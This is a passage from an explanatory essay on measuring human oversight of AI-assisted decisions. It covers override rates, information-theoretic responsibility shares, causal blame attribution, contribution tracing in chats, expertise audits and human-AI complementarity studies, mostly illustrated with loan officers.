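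On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Some human involvement therefore depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, and a user who waits for its questions will miss the mistakes it makes confidently.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions alone doesn't show whether the agent needed less help, the staff had stopped watching closely, or both.

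### How to read an override rate

The same problem arises for the loan officers. The override rate depends on how often the system is right as well as on what the officer does. Let *a* again be the share of the system's answers that are right, and *r* and *w* the shares of right and wrong answers that the officer follows. Then

override rate = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

A perfect reviewer follows every right answer and no wrong one, so their override rate equals the system's error rate, 1 − *a*. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, this reviewer overrides it about ten times in 1,000 files. In a batch of 100 files, there is a 37% chance that the reviewer has nothing to override (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and leaves the same record as someone who accepts every answer without reading the files. After 300 files the chance is still about 5%. These figures illustrate Baum and Laux's point that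 a watchful person who does not intervene may still be overseeing the system.

A low override rate is better evidence of rubber-stamping if the bank knows how often the system is wrong. An officer cannot correct more errors than they make overrides, so

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / system's error rate.

Suppose an audit finds that the system gets 10% of applications wrong, and an officer overrides it in 1%. That officer corrects at most one error in ten, even if they say they read carefully. The reason could be a lack of time or authority rather than effort.

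A higher override rate doesn't prove that an officer is doing better, because an override either corrects an error or introduces one. The table assumes 1,000 applications, of which the system gets 100 wrong.

| Officer | Overrides | Of wrong answers | Of right answers | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 60 files at random | 60 | 6 | 54 | 148 |
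| Weighs each file | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Tosses a coin | 500 | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The second and third officers have the same override rate, but one makes the decisions much worse and the other improves them. The officer who tosses a coin catches as many errors as the officer who weighs each file, but also overrides 450 correct answers. If accepting a wrong answer and overriding a correct one are equally bad, overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions only when more than half of the overrides are of wrong answers.

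A bank that rewards overrides to discourage rubber-stamping may therefore get more officers like the second one. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed.

A weaker test is whether someone overrides wrong answers more often than right ones. The hotline workers passed it: they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and less than 34% of the right ones. This is evidence that they were responding to something about the families, even though they missed many errors.

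Review times can help to interpret a low rate. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a software-assisted process to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so the doctors were not judging the claims individually, regardless of how many rejections were wrong. Longer times are less informative, because a file can stay open on the screen while the reviewer does something else.

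Override rates also miss some of a system's influence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) describes an experiment with 2,140 lay participants. When people decided on government loans, seeing a risk score made them more cautious about risk and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Similarly, a flag could lead a loan officer to give default more weight than the bank's policy does, and so to agree with the flag after careful thought. The bank would record an agreement, although the officer would have granted the loan if there had been no flag.

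The hardest part for a lender is finding out which answers were wrong, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The bank can count the overrides that ended in default but not the reliable applicants it turned away, so its records will tend to make disagreeing with the AI look worse than agreeing with it. It can partly correct this by having a second officer judge some of the refused files without seeing the flag, by checking incomes against payslips, or by planting files with known errors.

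## Measuring the human's share in a decision

A lender often can't find out which of its refusals were wrong, but it knows what its system recommended and what each officer decided. From these records, it can estimate how closely officers' decisions depend on the system. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) define a human's *responsibility share* as the fraction of the uncertainty in their choices that the system's output does not explain. They intend it as a measure of causal responsibility, so a high share does not imply blame.

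### Entropy and the responsibility share

*Entropy* measures how unsure you are about something before you find it out. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, because neither side is likelier than the other, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of zero. If an officer refuses 22% of applicants, you could guess "granted" every time and usually be right, so the entropy of the officer's decision is only 0.76 bits. Let *X* be the officer's choice and *p*(*x*) the probability of each possible choice. Then

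H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Now suppose you learn what the system recommended, which is *Y*. The uncertainty that remains about the officer's choice, on average, is the *conditional entropy* H(*X*|*Y*). Dividing it by the original uncertainty gives the responsibility share:

Resp(*X*) = H(*X*|*Y*) / H(*X*) = [H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*Y*)] / H(*X*),

where H(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the two taken together. The share is 0 if the system's output completely determines the choice, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help you predict the choice at all.

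Take an officer who refuses 90% of the 200 flagged applications and 5% of the other 800.

1. The officer refuses 180 + 40 = 220 applications out of 1,000, so H(*X*) = −0.22 log₂ 0.22 − 0.78 log₂ 0.78 ≈ 0.760 bits.
2. For a flagged application, the chance of refusal is 90%, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. For an unflagged one it is 5%, which leaves 0.286 bits.
3. Since 20% of applications carry a flag, H(*X*|*Y*) = 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286 ≈ 0.323 bits.
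4. The share is 0.323 / 0.760 ≈ 0.42.

Knowing the flag therefore removes 58% of the uncertainty about this officer's decisions, and Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining 42% to the human. The officer who follows every flag scores 0, because knowing the flag removes all the uncertainty, while the coin-tosser scores 1.

### Independence without quality

The share measures the officer's independence from the system. Comparing officers who handle the same 1,000 files shows that it does not depend on whether the officer's own part was careful, fair or correct.

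| Officer | Overrides | Responsibility share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every flag | 0 | 0 |
| Does the opposite of every flag | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reads the files, then grants 20 flagged applications and refuses 40 others | 60 | 0.42 |
| Draws lots to pick 20 flagged applications to grant and 40 others to refuse | 60 | 0.42 |
| Tosses a coin for every file | about 500 | 1 |

The officer who always decides against the flag changes every answer, but anyone who knows the flag can predict the decision, so that officer's share is zero. The officer who reads the files gets the same score as the one who draws lots, although only the first responds to anything about the applicants.

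The share can also understate a person's independence. Suppose another officer decides all 1,000 files before the flags appear and makes the same decisions as the officer with the 0.42 share. This officer also scores 0.42, even though the flags had no influence. The decisions and the flags match because both depend on the same facts, such as a low income. A bank could distinguish copying from independent agreement by hiding the flags on a random sample of files and checking whether the officer's decisions match them less closely there.

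The measure is undefined for a loan officer who grants every loan, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Douer and Meyer point out that a person's share is the same whether they have to approve an action or can only stop it, as long as they make the same choices from the same information.

### What people did with better and worse systems

Douer and Meyer also used the measure to predict behaviour. Their model assumes a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate they and the system are and combines both sources of information optimally. Such a person relies more on a good system than on a poor one, so their share falls as the system improves and rises with their own ability.

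Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared these predictions with what people did. (The formula in that paper misprints H(*Y*) in the numerator as H(*X*), which would change the 0.42 in the loan example to 0.37.) In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw one rectangle at a time and decided whether it was an intact or a defective item. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights of the two kinds overlapped. A red or green light showed how the system had classified the item.

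Half of the students got an easy version of the task, in which a person judging alone could be right about 87% of the time. The others got a hard version, in which a person alone could be right about 69% of the time. Every student judged 100 items with a system that was right 87% of the time and 100 with one that was right 69% of the time. The table calls students and systems "accurate" at the 87% level and "weak" at the 69% level.

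| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The shares moved in the predicted direction, and three of the four came fairly close to the prediction. The exception was weak students with an accurate system, who should have left nearly everything to it but kept almost half of the decision.

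This made their results worse than if they had looked only at the light. Douer and Meyer measured the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart by the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. The accurate system alone scored 2.3, which corresponds to being right about 87% of the time. The weak students who used it scored 2.0, or about 84%. They had noticed that this system was the better of the two, but they adjusted their judgments to its signals only about half as much as they should have. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability.

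A larger share therefore indicated a mistake here. If a bank set its officers a target share of 40%, the weak students would meet it, but a rational person in their place would not.

The second experiment shows when a weak judge has good reason to rely less on an accurate system. All 30 students got the hard version of the task, and both systems were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. But one had a very cautious threshold. It caught 99.6% of the defective items but also showed a red light for 65% of the intact ones, so only about half of its red lights were right. The model predicted that the students' share would be 73% with this system, and it was actually 85%. The other system weighed the two kinds of error as the students' pay did. With that system, the predicted share was 12% and the actual share was 43%, much as before. Similarly, a loan officer has more to decide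 if the vendor has tuned the default warning to catch every possible defaulter and the bank also wants to lend to people who will repay.

Predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98 across the six conditions, but a correlation can be almost perfect even when the predictions are far from the measured values, as the 12% prediction was both times. The students, most of them engineers, also learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out.

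### Working with a far more capable system

In Douer and Meyer's calculated examples, a rational person's share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling the cases apart, on the scale used in the experiments. The share approaches zero as the gap widens. If the system also has all the person's information and both want the same outcomes, telling the person to pay more attention won't help. The person can follow the system and contribute almost nothing, or contribute more and make the results worse, as the weak students did.

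Douer and Meyer think that designers and regulators will have to choose between letting such systems work alone and accepting worse performance to keep people involved. They warn against keeping people in the process only to satisfy a rule, because those people may take the blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a similar case in a cheese factory. When an alert says that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty 90% of the time. At that accuracy, even when an operator believes the container still holds milk, there is a 99.8% chance that the alert is right. Checking in person takes 15 minutes and costs about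 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a container with milk in it costs about 5,000 shekels. The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, which makes the operator's share in the decision zero.

The researchers then described a case to five people at the factory, in which an operator obeys a false alert and ruins 2,000 litres of milk half an hour after the shift supervisor filled the container. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four, including the finance and quality managers, held the operator responsible for the loss. The supervisor argued that the operator could have called first. That is fair for this container, since the milk normally lasts four hours, but calling on every alert would save little more than one shekel on average. The managers judged one bad outcome, whereas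 the share describes a policy that is right nearly every time.

People may also mean different things when they call someone responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), a study of teams that assess loan applications, used separate sliders for whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. The responsibility share is closest to the first.

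A person whose share is near zero can still be useful. Suppose an officer follows an excellent system on 990 files and grants ten flagged loans because the payslips show that someone mistyped the income. The officer's share is only 0.08, but ten people have a loan because of what the officer knew. Douer and Meyer's prediction doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the person's ability is the same on every file. Even when the AI is far more capable, a person can contribute information that it lacks or decide which outcomes matter.

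### Judging past decisions

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than two billion dollars through one trader's unauthorised deals, after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning and something goes wrong.

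The person's share of responsibility can also be calculated from the records of a long series of past decisions. The records must include the system's output and the person's choice in each case, and cover a period in which neither the person nor the system changed much. The result shows how much the decisions as a whole depended on the system during that period, but not how much any single decision did, so a bank, for example, can't use it to judge one disputed loan.

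For a single event, they propose two other measures. One is the person's share in forming the information behind the decision. An investigator estimates three probabilities of default: one from the system's output alone, one from the person's own evidence alone, and one from both together. If *D* is the distance between two such estimates, then

information share = *D*(both, system) / [*D*(both, system) + *D*(both, human)].

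One measure of the human's share uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. The share is high when the combined estimate is close to what the person's own evidence suggests.

The other measure is how reasonable the action was. If *U* is the expected value of an action, given everything the person knew, then

reasonableness = e^*U*(chosen action) / e^*U*(best action).

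The best action scores 1, and worse ones score less.

Their worked example can be adapted to the loan office, where one applicant in five defaults. The system flags an applicant, which raises the probability of default to 72%. The officer has strong evidence of a secure income, which by itself would put the probability at 1%. Combining the two sources gives a probability of 8%. The officer's information share is then 79%, even though the system is generally more accurate than the officer. Suppose that a correct decision is worth 10 points, a needless refusal loses 10 and a default loses 20. Granting the loan has an expected value of 7.6 and refusing it −8.4, so granting scores 1. The borrower then defaults, as 8% of such borrowers will, but the decision was still entirely reasonable.

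These measures can help an investigator avoid judging a decision by its result. But they require someone to reconstruct the probabilities and put a value on each outcome, which the people in a dispute may not agree on. The scores also depend on the units used for the values, except for the score of the best action. In the example, refusing the loan scores practically zero, but it scores 0.20 if we divide all the values by ten, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

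The information share also describes how a rational person would have used the evidence, not how this officer used it. An officer who saw the proof of income, ignored it and granted the loan as a favour to a friend would get the same two scores. The measures can therefore show that the evidence justified a decision, but not that the officer made the decision because of it.

### Blame relative to an alternative

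Another approach starts from what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each part of a process depends on the others and on chance. By changing one equation and leaving the rest alone, one can calculate the effect of a different action. They define the blameworthiness of an action *a*, compared with a reference action *a*′, as

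δ(*a*, *a*′) = max{0, P(bad outcome | *a*) − P(bad outcome | *a*′)}.

They then multiply this by a factor between 0 and 1, which allows for any costs that the action saved.

Suppose a bank's officers used to decide every application and got 8% wrong. The bank now lets an AI system decide when its confidence is high and sends the rest to an officer, and 10% of decisions are wrong. Blameworthiness for the change is the increase in the error rate, 0.02, or 0.01 if the bank halves it because the new process is cheaper. This figure applies to the managers' decision to introduce the system, not to any officer's work.

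The framework assigns responsibility for an error according to what a person would have decided alone. An error is *inevitable* if the person would also have got the case wrong, and *avoidable* otherwise. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin hold the person responsible for inevitable errors in cases that the AI passed to them. They assign responsibility for all other errors to the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on.

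One study applied a method for measuring human responsibility to chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The stronger classifier alone had an F1 score, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, of 0.896, while the combination scored 0.831. The combination made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The AI had referred only two of the inevitable cases to the "doctor", who was therefore responsible for two of the 158 errors. Since no real doctor took part, the study demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about how doctors behave.

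In their other case, GPT-4 replaced one of two human essay graders. They treated the original human grades as correct, so any mistake in those grades would have counted against the new arrangement.

To use the framework, a bank needs a model of its process, a definition of a bad outcome, a reference action and, for each disputed file, a good estimate of what an officer would have decided alone. With these, it can work out whether the new process made errors more likely, and which errors an officer would have prevented. The answer depends on the reference action, because a process may make more errors than officers working alone but fewer than the AI working alone.

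Assigning responsibility from these results requires choosing a standard. In the 83 inevitable cases where the AI did not ask for help, asking would have changed nothing. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still assign these errors to the AI and the designer because they think an AI should always consider asking, though they acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive. Their rule also treats automation bias oddly. Suppose the AI passes a file to an officer with the note "probable default", and the officer refuses a loan that they would have granted without the note. The error is avoidable, so the rule assigns it to the AI and the designer, even if the officer had the payslip.

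### Setting goals in a conversation

All of these measures treat a decision as a choice between fixed options. But many people now have long conversations with a language model and decide what they want as they go. Suppose a credit manager spends an afternoon writing a new lending policy with a chatbot. There is no flag to follow or override, and the final text doesn't show who had which idea.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called COTRACE. It divides each goal into an outcome, such as a lending policy, and a set of *requirements*, the smallest conditions that someone could check with a yes or no. A contribution is *direct* if it explicitly creates or changes a requirement, and *indirect* if it gives the other side a reason to do so.

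For example, the manager asks for a fair rule for people who were recently unemployed, and the chatbot writes that they need six months in a permanent job. The chatbot contributed this requirement directly, and the manager contributed to it indirectly by asking for a rule. The manager then notices a gap in the draft and adds that parental leave counts as employment. The manager contributed this addition directly, and the chatbot contributed to it indirectly by writing the draft.

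COTRACE processes a conversation in four steps, mostly with other language models as judges:

1. It identifies the outcomes and splits every message into single actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting. It labels an action as *shaping* if it proposes goals or requirements, and as *executing* if it carries them out.
2. It lists the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted each one.
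3. It decides whether earlier actions influenced each requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and scores the strength of the influence from 1 to 5.
4. It adds up the scores for each participant and each kind of action.

Kim and colleagues analysed 638 real conversations from five chat services, about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Humans did 75% to 89% of the shaping, depending on the task, and the models did 96% to 99% of the executing. But the models' share of the shaping grew as the goals became more specific. They rarely set the overall aim, but they created 33% of the individual requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. The credit manager may therefore have chosen the purpose of the policy but not the six months, even though that number determines who gets a loan.

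How people phrase their requests greatly affects how much they contribute. In simulations where language models also played the users, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under normal conditions and 70% when the simulated users only hinted vaguely at what they wanted. Creating more requirements was almost unrelated to the quality of the result.

Users seem to misjudge how much they contribute. Ten people planned a trip with a language model, rated their contribution on a five-point scale, and then saw COTRACE's analysis. Afterwards, they rated their part in carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on average. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages shown may have influenced the new ratings, so the drop doesn't prove that the new ratings were more accurate.

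COTRACE's labels were correct in 92% to 97% of the cases that one of its developers checked by hand. A different judge model ranked the conversations similarly by how much users had shaped them (a correlation of 0.84), but its assignment of actions to requirements overlapped only 70% with the original model's. Differences of a few percentage points in one conversation therefore mean little.

One participant made the more basic complaint that the tool had credited them with no part in the execution, although they had used the model's suggestions as a starting point and then chosen among them. "I guess it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items," they explained. A log contains the choice but not the thought behind it. This is a serious gap for decisions like the loan officer's, which consist almost entirely of choosing. The responsibility share has the opposite weakness,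 because it depends only on the choices, not on who came up with the options.

Percentages also suggest that a joint effort can be divided into separate parts. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses mathematical research with AI, argues that a split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless one specifies what it measures, such as time or amount of text. Even then, the parts may depend on each other. A human may simplify a problem so that an AI can prove an intermediate result, which the human then uses to finish the proof. The proof depends on both, so no fraction describes what each contributed. COTRACE specifies what it measures, but the same difficulty arises with a requirement that the chatbot wrote because of the manager's question, so the scores for direct and indirect influence are a convention for dividing the credit.

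### Why a trace does not settle accountability

Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that even a perfect record of who influenced what would not show who should answer for the result. Ye uses the term *contribution dissolution* for the blurring of human and AI contributions, which is becoming normal and can happen even when somebody fully stands behind the result. The deeper problem, in Ye's view, is *unowned judgment*, where AI has shaped a judgment and no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. A record can show where a judgment came from, but not whether it was legitimate to use AI for it, how much credit the person deserves, or who has to put things right after an error, because these depend on the duties and norms of the setting.

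In an exercise by Kim and colleagues, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used COTRACE to review how others had used a language model for an assignment. They found broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student a score of 0 while the other left the original 100 unchanged. They disagreed about what the assignment allowed, or how much that should matter, and a more precise trace would not have resolved the disagreement.

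Ye's main example is peer review. Ye considers it acceptable for a reviewer to take an objection from a language model if they check it against the paper, agree with it and can defend it. Another reviewer might submit an objection that they can't explain, and the trace could be the same. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had broken a ban on language models, and rejected hundreds of papers in connection with the violations. Ye objects that detecting AI use reveals little about which judgments the reviewers had delegated, or whether they could have defended them. The detection did serve the separate purpose of enforcing a ban that those reviewers were supposed to follow.

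Traces can also discourage honesty. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often used AI but hid it from colleagues who might think them lazy or careless. If people lose credit because of a trace, they will turn to private tools that leave none. Similarly, if a bank punished officers for a low responsibility share, they might override a few flags at random, which would raise the share without anyone reading a file.

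Ye proposes checkpoints for the judgments that matter most, instead of a complete record. At each one, a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. The credit manager would have to explain why the policy requires six months in a permanent job and not three, no matter who first typed the number.

Ye's article is a position paper and does not test whether such checkpoints work. Their weakness is that people can learn to defend a judgment they had no part in. An officer might sign a refusal without reading the file, look up the reasons when the applicant complains, and explain them well. That officer would own the decision in Ye's sense without having contributed to it. Asking for the explanation before the letter goes out would make this harder. A record of what the officer had opened by then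 would show whether they could have known the reasons.

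## Measuring whether the human's part improves the outcome

A loan officer can read every file, defend each decision well and still make more bad decisions than an AI system would have made alone. To improve on the system, the officer has to know something about the applicants that is not available to the system. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a statistical test for this kind of knowledge.

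### Cases that look alike to the algorithm

A loan officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the system could still improve its predictions, so comparing their accuracy would not show whether the officer helps. For example, the officer may weigh income and debts poorly but learn in conversation that an applicant's main customer is about to go bankrupt.

The test therefore compares cases that look the same to the algorithm. Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and credit history, and the officer trusts only one of them. If that applicant repays and the other defaults, the officer may have been lucky, but if this happens in most such pairs, the officer probably knows something that isn't in the data.

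Let *F* be the data available to the algorithm, *J* the human's judgement and *O* the outcome. The null hypothesis is that the judgement adds nothing once we know the data:

H₀: *O* ⊥ *J* | *F*,

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given". The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose data are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human judgements and leave the outcomes where they are.
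3. Count the errors in the shuffled records and compare them with the errors in the real ones.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of shuffled records that do better than the real ones, with ties split at random, is approximately the p-value.

A pair affects the result only if both the judgements and the outcomes differ, because otherwise a swap changes nothing. The officer who follows every flag produces no such pairs, since identical data lead to identical flags. The coin-tosser produces many but gets only about half of them right. The test can therefore distinguish the coin-tosser from the careful officer.

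Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to hospitalise. A standard risk score, calculated from nine items such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, was arguably better at this than the doctors. They hospitalised 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it. Overall, 55% of their decisions were right. Hospitalising everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60% of cases and missed 2% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with about 1% for the doctors.

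The doctors still used information that the score did not include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, there were 44 in which swapping the two decisions would have changed the number of errors. In 42 of them, the doctors had hospitalised the patient who needed it and sent the other one home (p < 0.001). They may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding more dangerous and are not part of the score.

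This is strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but it doesn't show how useful that information was. The result also concerns only those nine items, so an algorithm that used medication records might capture some of what the doctors knew. Alur and colleagues warn against treating a failed test as a recommendation to automate, since there can be other reasons to want a human to decide.

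### When the human tries to change the outcome

The test assumes that the judgement doesn't affect the outcome, so it is a poor fit for college advisers, who talk to struggling students in order to change what happens to them. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to a randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which students with specially trained advisers and an early-warning algorithm got better grades and graduated more often than students with ordinary advising. The trial showed that the whole package worked, but not how much of the benefit came from the advisers' judgement.

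An adviser's action counts as *expertly targeted* if it improves the student's result, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and it works better because of that information. Records of students' data, advisers' actions and results provably cannot establish this by themselves, because an expert adviser and an inexpert one could leave identical records. The adapted test can only find actions that might qualify.

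Of 20 kinds of action, five predicted later results among students who had looked nearly alike to an algorithm. These five made up 67% of everything the advisers did. Schechtman and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of the actions were potentially expert, and add three cautions:

- *The adviser may not have used any extra information.* The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes. One adviser had arranged a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult, which no administrative record would have suggested.
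- *Good help can look harmful.* Three of the five actions predicted worse results, including asking a student to make an appointment. Advisers mostly did this when students had missed meetings, so the students were probably in trouble already.
- *Something else may explain both the action and the result.* Advisers who recommended a timetable had students who were more likely to enrol again, but students who ask about next term's classes usually intend to come back anyway.

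The 67% figure is also on the high side because it counts every action of those five kinds, including routine ones. The researchers didn't have the algorithm's risk scores, so they matched students mainly on information the university had when they first enrolled. An adviser who only looked at last term's grades could therefore seem to have special knowledge, even though an algorithm could have used those grades too.

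The same cautions apply to a bank whose officers do more than predict. If an officer phones borrowers who seem likely to fall behind, those borrowers may default more often than the rest, even if every call helped. The bank could find out whether the calls help by choosing at random which of the at-risk borrowers to phone.

### Knowledge that changes the action

A loan officer can pass the expertise test without improving the bank's decisions. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a person's extra knowledge matters to a decision only if it changes what someone does. For example, an officer's information might improve the prediction by lowering the estimated risk of default from 10% to 5%, but the bank would have granted the loan at 10% anyway.

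*Decision value* is the expected improvement in outcomes from consulting the human, compared with acting on the system alone. To calculate it, let *b* be the probabilities according to the model, and *b*′ the probabilities after the human has added their information. Let *a* be the best action under *b*, let *R*(*a*, *b*′) be the expected reward of taking that action when the probabilities are *b*′, and let *V*(*b*′) be the expected reward of the best action under *b*′. *Boundary regret* is what the bank would lose by sticking with the model's action after hearing from the human:

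BR = *V*(*b*′) − *R*(*a*, *b*′).

It is zero if the model's action is still the best one. The central result is that the value of consulting the human equals the average boundary regret:

E[*V*(*b*′)] − *V*(*b*) = E[BR].

The proof starts from the fact that, before the officer speaks, the possible new probabilities average out to the old ones. Sticking with the model's action therefore has the same expected reward as before, so any gain must come from cases where the action changes. Shah and colleagues present this as a form of a classical result about the value of information, and they checked it in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

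Suppose the model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.30, and the loan officer's information is equally likely to change that estimate to 0.15 or 0.45. If a default and a wrongly refused loan cost the same, the bank should refuse only when the risk is above 0.50. It grants the loan either way, so the officer's information adds no value to this decision.

Now suppose a default costs 0.6 and a wrongly refused loan costs 0.4. If the risk of default is *p*, refusing is cheaper when 0.6*p* > 0.4(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 0.40.

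| Risk of default | Expected cost of granting | Expected cost of refusing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (model alone) | 0.18 | 0.28 | Grant |
| 0.15 (good news from the officer) | 0.09 | 0.34 | Grant |
| 0.45 (bad news from the officer) | 0.27 | 0.22 | Refuse |

With only the costs changed and the same knowledge as before, the officer changes the action half the time and saves 0.27 − 0.22 = 0.05 each time, so the value is 0.025 per case. If a default costs 6,000 euros and a wrongly refused loan 4,000, this is 250 euros per application, which the bank can compare with the cost of the officer's time.

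Shah and colleagues found the same effect in chest X-rays. They combined an AI classifier with readings from five radiologists, who each looked for five conditions. They then compared how much a reading improved the prediction with how much boundary regret it produced. When missed diseases and false alarms counted equally, the two measures were positively correlated for every radiologist and condition, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, the average correlation was close to zero. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease, 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition had no boundary regret.

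This matters when experts have time for only some of the cases. When false positives and false negatives were weighted equally and radiologists could review 10% of the images, choosing images by expected boundary regret gained about twice as much as choosing them by how much the radiologist would improve the prediction. Choosing the images closest to the decision threshold did nearly as well and is much easier. The study treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as correct, so a radiologist who was right when most of the others were wrong would have counted as mistaken.

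Boundary regret measures what the human's information would be worth if someone used it perfectly. In the loan example, that is 0.025 per case, but an officer who cautiously refuses both kinds of applicant raises the average cost from 0.18 to 0.28.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*Complementarity* means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. A study that only compares people who have AI with people who don't cannot establish this, because the AI alone might have done better still.

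In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older AI that did not generate text or images. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that working together produced a gain of 0.46 when the human was stronger and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains.

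The same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI, which found the loss of 0.35, covers almost entirely different experiments but shows much the same pattern. One new finding is that combinations did better when the human and the AI did different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to have loan officers verify incomes and leave the forecast to the system.

Complementarity requires people to be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and someone to be able to tell which cases those are. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive, and used the most common answer from three people for each item. Without help, the people were right on 62.5% of items and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet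 on 65.3%. The people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

No method came close to that. Across 260 variations, choosing between the human and AI answers based on confidence scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better of the two alone. On items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, showing people three possible answers from the AI lowered accuracy to 20.6%, compared with 36.7% among people without help. Accuracy rose on items the AI got right, so the average barely changed and would have hidden the loss. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which AI still made many mistakes, so there is probably less to gain on easier tasks.

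An earlier study with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, had similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that combining human and AI answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. A better confidence score might help. In the *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) experiment, all the AI systems were right 66% of the time, but people were more likely to achieve complementarity with those whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

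Studies of doctors also show that the apparent benefit depends on what is being compared. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the accuracy of senior orthopaedic doctors from 59% to 83%. This compares the doctors with their own first attempts at the same cases, so it doesn't show that they improved on the model.

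### What loan officers add

Loan officers may have a better chance of improving the outcome than the participants in most experiments, because they can talk to the applicant. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, gave a random half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine's credit score. The lenders with the slider reduced their credit risk more on average than those without it, but all the lenders in the study were giving customers time to pay for goods, which is less risky than making a long loan.

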